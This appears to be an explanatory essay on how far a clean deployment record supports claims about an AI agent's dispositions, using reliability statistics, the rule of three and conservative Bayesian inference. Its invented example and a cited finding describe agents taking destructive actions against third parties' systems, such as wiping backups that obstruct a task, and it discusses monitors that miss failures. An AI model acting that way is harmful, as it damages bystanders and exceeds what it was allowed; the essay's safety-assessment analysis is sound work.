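# What an incident-free deployment record can show about an AI model's dispositions

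## The argument from a clean record

Companies that build large AI models have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and later whether to trust it with more. They base these decisions partly on the history of its use. The argument is that people have used the model a great deal and nobody has recorded anything serious, so the model is unlikely to be disposed to serious misbehaviour. Sometimes companies use the history of older models to draw this conclusion about a newer one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, relies in part on the lack of warning signs from models the company had already deployed.

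Engineers have long argued this way about machines and software, often under the name "proven in use". Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, say the need for such arguments arises when someone wants to use a product with a service history in an environment it wasn't designed for. One of their examples is a commercial off-the-shelf component going into a safety system.

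A model that damaged strangers' computers in one session out of every hundred would be very unlikely to run for months unnoticed. A long clean record therefore rules out some dispositions, but it is hard to say which. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), written for the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that officials had accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is a little unfair to a long record, because ten million safe pulls of the trigger would be excellent evidence that the gun was empty, unless the cylinder had jammed on an empty chamber or somebody had swapped the gun. Most of the trouble with clean records arises in similar ways, when the deployment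 never included the conditions that would lead the model to cause harm, or when the model has changed since the record was collected.

### An invented example

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network. Each of these actions is a tool call, and a session runs from the user's instruction to the end of the task. In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent has run 10 million sessions in six months, or about 55,000 a day. The average session lasts 15 minutes and contains 20 tool calls, so the total is 200 million tool calls and 2.5 million hours of operation, or about 285 years for a single agent working without a break. The developer has recorded no case of the agent taking a destructive action against a third party's system, which means deleting, overwriting or disabling something on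 a computer that belongs to neither the user nor the developer.

These figures are all invented and are called the example record from here on. Later sections apply each correction to them to show how much of the original reassurance remains. The kind of misbehaviour is realistic enough. When Anthropic investigated real cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, it found a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

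### Three claims in one

The developer would like to say that the agent is unlikely to attack other people's systems. Getting there from the log takes three claims, which are easy to run together:

1. Few incidents entered the record.
2. Few failures occurred.
3. The model would rarely fail in the situations that matter.

The developer can directly check only one of these claims, the one about the record. The other two are inferences, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

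A *failure* is one occurrence of the misbehaviour that the claim is about, whether or not anyone noticed it. An *incident* is a failure that somebody noticed and recorded. If the agent wipes a database on a stranger's server and the owner blames a faulty disk, that is a failure but not an incident. It becomes an incident if the owner complains and the developer traces the damage to a session and logs it. A *clean record* is a period of operation with no incident of the stated kind. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm, so even the unlogged wipe would count as an incident under its definition. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes what happened from what somebody recorded.

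Whether a record is clean also depends on how the developer defines failure. The US aviation regulator treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and inspectors found cracks in many of the blades in the space shuttle's main engines. The engines' defenders came to count only a completely fractured blade as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He allowed that the new definition might be justified if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between missions, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

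The example record is similarly limited. It covers destructive actions, so it would still be clean if the agent had made thousands of attempts that stopped at a password prompt. A developer who worries about what the agent tends to try would want to count those attempts as well. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. "No serious incidents" is not explicit until someone defines "serious".

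### From failures to rates

Suppose that no failure went unnoticed, so the example record does cover six months without a destructive action. The strength of this evidence depends on the *exposure*, which is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, counted in a stated unit. The exposure of the example record is at most 10 million sessions, or 2.5 million agent-hours. It is lower if some sessions gave the agent no opportunity to fail. For example, an agent tidying a spreadsheet on a machine with no network connection could not have reached a third party's system, so that session is no evidence of whether the agent would damage one.

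The *rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure. An agent with an underlying rate of one failure per million sessions would produce about ten failures, on average, over a record of this length. Low rates matter because future exposure may be enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents all the time, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

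The right unit for measuring a failure rate depends on the system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest a rate over time for a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong, they suggest the probability of failure each time it is needed. For flight-control electronics, a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

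Littlewood and Strigini warn that software reliability, whatever the unit, is always measured in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For an AI agent, the environment includes its *operational profile*, the mix of situations it meets in use and the share of each. A failure rate therefore depends on both the agent and its operational profile, and it can change when the profile changes even if the model stays the same.

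### From rates to dispositions

The claim that the model would rarely fail in the situations that matter is different, because some of those situations may never have come up. A *disposition* is what a model would tend to do in a given kind of situation, even one that has not arisen. The standard example in philosophy is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Suppose the agent would wipe a third party's backups if it found that they were the only obstacle to finishing a task. If no session in the six months presented that obstacle, the agent had this disposition throughout without it causing any failures.

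Reliability engineers draw a closely related distinction between failures and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause. A fault can lie dormant, producing no error until something activates it. A system can therefore operate correctly for a period and still contain a fault that could cause a failure.

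The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of the software faults behind them took effect only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Schäbe and Braband, relying on some guesses about how heavily hospitals used the machines, estimated that they ran for around 50,000 flawless hours before the first overdose. The fault had been in the software from the start. Operators also needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it, so the same experience that would have seemed to strengthen a clean record made this failure more likely.

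Like a fault in a conventional program, a large model's disposition can exist for a long time without producing a single event. The parallel is useful but loose. An engineer who finds a fault can usually identify the lines responsible and change them, whereas a model's tendency to act in some way can seldom be traced to a specific part of the model, and it may appear on one run but not on the next with the same input.

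### Where the record fits in a safety case

Developers and regulators increasingly want this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its illustrative objective for a general-purpose model is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. A more modest objective for the agent in the example might be to keep destructive actions against third parties below a stated rate. The scope would be this version of the agent, with these permissions and this kind of customer. The six-month log would be evidence, but the safety case would still need an argument connecting the log to the objective, because Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe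 until someone has argued convincingly otherwise.

A clean record could also be evidence for more than one kind of safety argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four families: the system is incapable of the harm (inability), existing restrictions would stop it (control), it could do the harm but will not (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Inferring a disposition from a clean record is a trustworthiness argument. But an agent would also leave a clean record if it lacked the skill to break into anything, or if a firewall kept blocking its attempts. Someone who cares only about next month's damage may not need to know which explanation is right, but someone about to give the agent more skill or wider permissions does, because either change could remove what had been preventing incidents.

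### When the inference would be sound

Careful people accept a version of this argument in aviation. A type of airliner may make a hundred million flights or more over its life, but might make only a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests alone can't justify confidence that the type will never fail in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a solution. Regulators initially need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying, and they can get it from the flight tests and the assurance work done during development. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger, and so on.

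The equivalent for the example record would be that the same agent, doing the same sort of work, will probably have another quiet half-year. That is a good deal less than a conclusion about what the agent is disposed to do, and even so it has conditions attached. Schäbe and Braband give a list of them, as does Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The two lists overlap heavily but differ in temper. Schäbe and Braband are content if the statistical assumptions hold approximately and plausibly. Ladkin wants them to hold rigorously, and doubts that anyone could show this for something as complicated as an operating system. Put in terms of the example record, and with the choice of unit added, the conditions are these:

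- The unit of exposure fits the way failures arise. Ten million sessions, 2.5 million hours and 200 million tool calls describe the same six months, but they are not interchangeable as counts of the chances the agent had to fail.
- The sessions are independent trials, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another once the underlying rate is known.
- The system stayed the same throughout the six months and will stay the same over the period the claim covers, an assumption known as *stationarity*. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component with its bugs fixed usually counts as a different component. Where the record comes from an earlier model, the new one has to be sufficiently similar, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed.
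- Every failure entered the record as an incident. Ladkin includes failures that some other malfunction masked at the time.
- The mix of situations behind the record matches the mix in the period or setting that the claim is about. Ladkin asks for an identical distribution of inputs, Schäbe and Braband for a representative environment.

Each of these five assumptions is doubtful in real deployments of AI agents. If they all held, arithmetic would be enough to draw a conclusion about the failure rate from 10 million sessions without an incident.

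## The bound that zero failures support

Even if all five conditions hold, the log is consistent with more than one failure rate. An agent that never fails would produce 10 million clean sessions, but one that fails once in 50 million sessions would probably do so too, and one that fails once in 5 million might with some luck. We can calculate how likely a clean log is at each rate.

### Deriving the bound

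Let p be the probability that the agent fails in any one session. The probability that it gets through n sessions without failing is then (1 − p)^n. Over 10 million sessions, an agent that fails once in 50 million sessions has an 82% chance of no failures. At one failure in 5 million the chance falls to 14%, and at one in a million it is about 1 in 22,000.

There is no natural point at which to stop believing in luck. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5% and rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less often than that. The highest rate left standing satisfies

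(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A simpler formula is nearly as accurate. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the "rule of three". It gives the *zero-failure bound*, the highest failure rate that a clean record does not rule out at a stated confidence. For the example record, the bound is 3.0 in 10 million, or about one failure in 3.3 million sessions. The rule slightly overestimates the bound in small samples (after 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples above 30.

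Nearly the same reasoning works for hours of operation, which don't divide into separate trials. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the Poisson model gives the probability of no failures in T hours as e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound λ = 3.0/T. For the 2.5 million agent-hours in the example record, the bound is 1.2 failures per million hours, or one in about 95 years of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how the per-trial and per-hour models are connected. A program that receives K inputs an hour, and fails on each with probability p, runs for t hours without failing with probability (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−Ktp) when p is small. At four sessions an hour, the hourly bound is therefore the same as the earlier one in different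 units.

For a confidence level c other than 95%, written as a fraction, only the constant changes, to −ln(1 − c).

| Confidence | Constant | Bound for the example record | Average failures per billion sessions at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 in 14.4 million sessions | 69 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1 in 4.3 million | 230 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1 in 2.2 million | 461 |

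Engineers sometimes use the 50% figure as a best estimate of the failure rate. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide from an engineering software company, advises care with it: "We are not really 50% confident of anything". The figure is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 50% chance of occurring.

### Where the rule comes from

Doctors know the rule from *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. One of its examples concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make organs show up on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits this example.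 The rule puts the new agent's risk at no more than 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. So 167 patients without a reaction are no reason to think the new agent safer, because there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in the same number of patients given the old agent.

During a boom in endoscopic surgery, some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues reminded them to work out how large the risk could still be despite such results.

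The rule is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The one-sided version of their method sets the upper limit on a failure rate at the rate that would produce a result as good as the observed one, or better, only 5% of the time. No result is better than zero failures, so for a clean record the calculation reduces to the equation above. The two-sided version also gives a lower limit and allows 2.5% at each end, which puts the upper limit at about 3.7/n. But a clean record has a lower limit of zero, and no rate can be below zero, so the usual "95%" interval actually has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out.

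An analyst has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided bound before seeing the data. If they use the one-sided version only when the count is zero, the resulting interval covers the truth less than 95% of the time for some true rates. The online calculator StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* dropped special treatment of this kind in 2007 for that reason. A developer who quotes 3/n for a clean record should have been ready to quote a one-sided bound if the record had contained failures.

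### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent fails less than once in 3.3 million sessions, because that probability also depends on how likely a bad agent was before the test.

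Suppose, as an extreme case, that a thousand developers each have an agent that fails on average once in 2 million sessions. After 10 million sessions each, about seven of them will have clean records by luck. Those seven can correctly calculate a bound of one failure in 3.3 million sessions, but their agents' true failure rate is higher than that. The method has still met its 95% confidence level, since fewer than 5% of the thousand developers got a false bound, but anyone who looks only at the clean records will find a false bound every time. Turning the bound into a probability about one particular agent requires Bayesian methods, which use a prior belief about how common bad agents are.

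The bound is also consistent with an agent that still fails occasionally. A failure rate of zero fits a clean record best because it makes that record most likely, but an agent that fails on average once in 10 million sessions would still produce this clean record 37% of the time. If the true rate were at the 95% bound, the next 10 million sessions would contain three failures on average, and the next billion would contain 300.

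These averages assume the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate may well be lower. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a period without failures, giving weight to all possible rates. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of no failures in a further period t is t₀/(t + t₀). For the example record, this gives a 50% chance of no failures in the next 10 million sessions and about a 1% chance of none in the next billion.

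Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to set safety limits and run into a similar misunderstanding, that the limits can't be exceeded. They run a computer model of a plant 59 times with varied inputs and take the worst output as the limit. Because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05, they can be 95% confident that the limit covers at least 95% of possible outputs. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, tried this on simulated data. They drew one sample of 58 outputs and then a thousand more samples of the same size, and in 224 of those the worst output was worse than in the first. This is consistent with the procedure's guarantee, which allows for some outputs beyond the limit.

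The bound can also mislead someone who uses it as a cautious estimate in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 4,300. Using that upper limit as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. After talking to medical experts, Smith and Winkler settled on a lower best estimate of the rate, which raised the chance to 5.3%, about three times as high. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, by using the worst-case false-alarm rate and then dismissing the first real alarm.

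### What one failure does

Suppose the developer now discovers a single destructive action in the six months. The chance of at most one failure in n sessions is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 4.7/n, so the bound for the example record rises from one failure in 3.3 million sessions to one in 2.1 million. A second failure would raise it to about one in 1.6 million.

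The first failure raises the bound by less than 60%. About 5.8 million further clean sessions, or three and a half months at the old pace, would bring it back to where it was. Pál and Makai tabulate the same trade-off for test runs. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are acceptable takes 297 runs if none fail, 472 if one fails and 626 if two fail.

A developer therefore has little statistical reason to prefer a record with no incidents to a record with one, though "no incidents" sounds much better in a public document. Anyone who redefines a borderline case to keep the count at zero lowers the bound by a factor of 1.6 but loses the best available evidence of how the agent fails. The logged failure might also lead to a fix, but then the sessions after the fix come from a changed agent.

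### Why very low rates are out of reach

Turned round, the rule says how much clean exposure a claim needs. To support a failure probability below p with confidence c takes

n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p)

clean trials. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use this formula to plan tests of software that guesses customers' ages at self-service tills. At 95% confidence, a failure rate below 5% takes 59 clean trials, one below 0.5% takes 598, and one below 0.2% takes 1,497. They leave out faces that the software would almost certainly judge correctly, because easy cases would inflate the score. Drug trials face the same demand. A post on the BMJ's blog site puts the number of patients needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction at 3,000.

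These numbers are manageable for modest claims, but not for the failure rates that safety engineers want for aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and an aircraft contains many systems that could fail.

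Butler and Finelli calculated how long a laboratory would have to wait for evidence at this level. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. A single copy on a test bench would take about 1.14 million years to produce its first failure. Ten thousand copies tested together would take 114 years, and a laboratory can rarely afford more than ten. The first failure would also give only a rough idea of the rate. They call a failure rate below one per 10 million hours "ultrareliable". The example record, at 1.2 per million hours, falls in their "moderate" band.

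Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. An observer with no particular prior belief must watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. Without them, according to Littlewood and Strigini, classical and Bayesian answers generally agree to within a factor of ten, so changing methods helps little when the evidence falls short by a factor of thousands.

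One way engineers have tried to avoid the wait is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the records of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Bugs that show up often are found early, so the later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fault that rare would have had roughly a 1-in-18 chance of appearing in the example record's 285 agent-years. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for an experimental program and found that reaching the aviation target would take 23 bug fixes, and that testers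 would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third bug.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This avoids the testing problem only if the versions are independent. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring one very reliable system. A developer who multiplies an agent's failure rate by the miss rate of a second model that watches it faces the same problem.

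### The miles a self-driving car would need

The best-known modern version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

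That claim takes the least driving to support. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. A precise estimate takes more miles because it depends on observing enough deaths, and at the human rate about 96 would occur in 8.8 billion miles.

The website Driverless Future objects that the report counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. This is fair, but counting fatal crashes would slightly increase the miles needed, because they are rarer than deaths and a lower rate takes more miles to demonstrate. The site also notes that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence, the coin-toss figure that PTC warns about. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's model and two similar ones for relying on the Gaussian distribution,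 which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That may matter for the estimates in billions of miles, but the 275 million figure comes from the binomial distribution, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, and the binomial is exact for a count of zero.

In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Even if nobody had died in 20 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 15 per 100 million miles, nearly fourteen times the human rate.

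### What the volume of AI use changes

Agents can build up exposure much faster than test cars. At 15 minutes a session, a bound of one failure per billion hours takes 12 billion clean sessions, or about 66 million a day for six months. That is 1,200 times the example record, but a very large AI service might reach it. It could then measure, at least after the fact, a rate that Butler and Finelli thought nobody could measure. Revisiting their own argument after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. What can be shown depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

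But the number of failures that the bound allows doesn't fall as volume grows. If the next six months bring as many sessions as the last six, the bound allows three failures on average, whether there are ten thousand sessions or ten trillion, because 3/n times n is always 3. If they bring ten times as many, it allows 30. This is discouraging for the developer of a fast-growing service, who always wants to make promises about more sessions than the service has already handled.

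Three failures may be tolerable if each one deletes a folder. For the worst harms, a clean record can't realistically provide enough evidence. Buhl and colleagues used a yearly target of one in ten million as an illustration. Showing that a deployment meets it at 95% confidence, from a clean record alone, would take 30 million years. Running more sessions each year wouldn't reduce that number, because the target covers the whole deployment and each year therefore counts as one trial.

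Volume in use also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, because users and bystanders bear the risk while the record accumulates. Tests before release could in principle supply that volume faster. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that a laboratory can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would cover as many inputs as about 1.1 million years of operation. An AI developer can also run thousands of simulated sessions at once. But someone or something still has to judge whether each session was free of incidents, and Butler and Finelli observed that this often takes longer than running the program.

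Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that computing had become cheap enough to make very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts now concerned the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the test oracle, which checks whether the outputs are right. Someone who reads 100,000 of the 10 million transcripts in the example record and finds nothing wrong has a bound of one failure in 33,000 sessions, not one in 3.3 million. If software checks the rest, the bound of one in 3.3 million depends on how reliably the software recognises failures. A developer who has 10 billion clean sessions, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker cannot recognise a destructive action, would learn more from testing the checker than from running another 10 billion sessions.

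## What prior beliefs add to a clean record

The zero-failure bound for 10 million clean sessions is the same whether the agent's developer has a good history or its earlier agents repeatedly deleted things. Bayes' theorem lets an assessor, the person judging whether the system is safe enough, take that history into account. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. They multiply the probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that an agent with that rate would have had n clean sessions, and rescale the results to add up to one. This produces the *posterior*, which, unlike the 95% confidence bound, gives the probability that this agent's rate is below a given figure.

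### Beta priors

The usual prior for a failure probability p is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). It is popular because it makes the posterior easy to calculate. After k failures in n sessions, the posterior is another Beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n − k in place of β. The two parameters therefore work like counts of imagined earlier failures and successes. The posterior mean of p is (α + k)/(α + β + n).

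Assessors who want to add as little as possible of their own generally choose one of two Beta priors. The uniform prior (α = β = 1) treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior (α = β = 0.5), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more probability near 0 and 1. Its attraction is that the answer doesn't depend on whether the assessor works with the rate itself or with, say, its logarithm. The two priors give different results for the example record:

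| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3.0 in 10 million | 1.9 in 10 million |
| Average failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Chance that the next 10 million sessions are clean | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Chance that the next billion sessions are clean | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The uniform prior is pessimistic rather than neutral, even though it reproduces the zero-failure bound almost exactly. Before any sessions are logged, it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the agent fails less than once in a million sessions. Jeffreys' prior gives about a 1 in 1,600 chance. Few developers would release an agent if they thought a failure rate that low was so unlikely.

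If the log contained ten failures, the choice between α = 1 and α = 0.5 would hardly matter, because the 95% limits would be 17.0 and 16.3 in 10 million. With no failures, the limit for α = 1 is more than 50% higher than the limit for α = 0.5. In the formula for the average, α is added to the number of failures, so changing it from 1 to 0.5 makes little difference when there are ten failures but halves the result when there are none. After a long clean record, the chance of a second one of the same length is 1/2^α, so an analyst who chose α = 0.1 would report a 93% chance of another clean half-year. The log gives no reason to prefer one value of α to another. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection to Beta priors for catastrophic failures. Choosing a prior for convenience is harmless when there are enough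 failures for the data to outweigh the prior, but safety-critical systems have few or none.

### Assuming the worst about the prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids that choice. It grew out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these beliefs, so the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

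Suppose the assessor gives probability t to a failure rate of at most e and 1 − t to a higher rate, without specifying how the probability is spread within either range. After n clean sessions, they want to know how confident they can be that the rate is at most b, where b is higher than e. The clean record multiplies the prior probability at each rate p by (1 − p)^n, which reduces it most at high rates. Their confidence is the fraction of the remaining probability that lies at or below b.

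To make that fraction as small as possible, put the whole of t at e, the highest rate allowed, where the record shrinks it most. Any of the remaining probability that fell between e and b would support the claim, so all of it should go above b. It should be only just above b, because the record would shrink it more at higher rates. The worst-case confidence is therefore

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

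The two-point prior matters because no other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives a lower answer, even though nobody believes that the rate must be one of two exact values.

An assessor of the example record might think there is a 50% chance that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million sessions, so t = 0.5 and e = 1 in 100 million. An agent with failure rate e would have a 90% chance of producing this clean record. If the bound b is 3 in 10 million, an agent failing at that rate would have a 5% chance of producing it, and the worst-case confidence is about 0.95. If b is 1 in 10 million, that chance rises to 37%, and the worst-case confidence is only about 0.71.

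The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The clean record multiplies the prior odds, t/(1 − t), by ((1 − e)/(1 − b))^n, which is about 18 for the looser bound and 2.5 for the tighter one. The rest depends on the assessor's starting point:

| Prior probability t of at most 1 in 100 million | Confidence in 3 in 10 million | Confidence in 1 in 10 million | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
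| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 5.2 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 3.0 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.8 in 10 million |

At even prior odds, the 95% bound is almost the same as the zero-failure bound. A more doubtful assessor should want a longer record than the rule of three suggests, and a more confident one can accept a shorter one.

A clean record of any length gives no support to a bound below e. The assessor did not specify how the probability t is spread between 0 and e, so in the worst case all of it lies above the claimed bound.

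The least favourable prior also depends on the question. With t = 0.5 and the same e, the worst prior for a bound of 3 in 10 million puts half the probability at that rate. Reusing this prior to predict the next 10 million sessions gives an 86% chance of no failures. The worst prior for that prediction puts the half at about 1 in 10 million, and the chance falls to 75%. This rate is low enough to be plausible after the first clean record, but high enough to make a failure in the next 10 million sessions likely. Zhao and colleagues, whose 2020 study of self-driving cars set out the formula above, warn that mistakes of this kind always err towards optimism. Incomplete logs can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that even cautious use of logs can produce dangerously optimistic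 claims if the logs show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

### The self-driving car again

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question of how many miles without a death would show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. They assumed that the manufacturer was aiming for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet this target needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

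The saving disappears if somebody dies. Under classical statistics a first failure raises the bound by less than 60%, but here the effect is much larger. In one of their examples, the claim is a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets its target. The formula requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does. The assessor had said only that the rate was probably at or below the target, so the worst case can put that belief at the lowest rate the study allows, one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the car having met its target.

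They also considered a car with a clean record in one city that is about to move to another, or to run a new version of its software. The assessor must estimate the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, the 69 million miles carry over in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first city required from scratch. The second city can require more miles because the assessor had a direct reason to think the car met its target in the first city, but has only the comparison between the two to go on in the second. Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city make the claim for the second harder to support. The worst case includes a small probability that the car is nearly perfect in the first city and inadequate in the second, and a very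 long clean record in the first makes that explanation more likely.

A follow-up, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), adds a direct belief about the new setting. Its example is a car that has driven through one winter and is starting a summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse and 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. Under these beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in a rate below one in a thousand from 84% to about 90%, after which more winter evidence adds little.

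### Stating more than one belief

An assessor who can defend several prior beliefs can use them all. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the worst-case chance, given any number of such beliefs, that a program handles its next m demands without failing.

Their main example shows how much the required testing can depend on the shape of an ordinary prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, which are below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those three probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands. Moving the middle boundary to one in 50,000 or one in 100,000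 changes this to 39,294 or 40,440, respectively. So an assessor who could defend only the three probabilities, but used the uniform prior for convenience, would stop testing after about a tenth of the demands they needed. Adding more intervals brings the worst case closer to the ordinary Bayesian answer, but the assessor has to justify each one.

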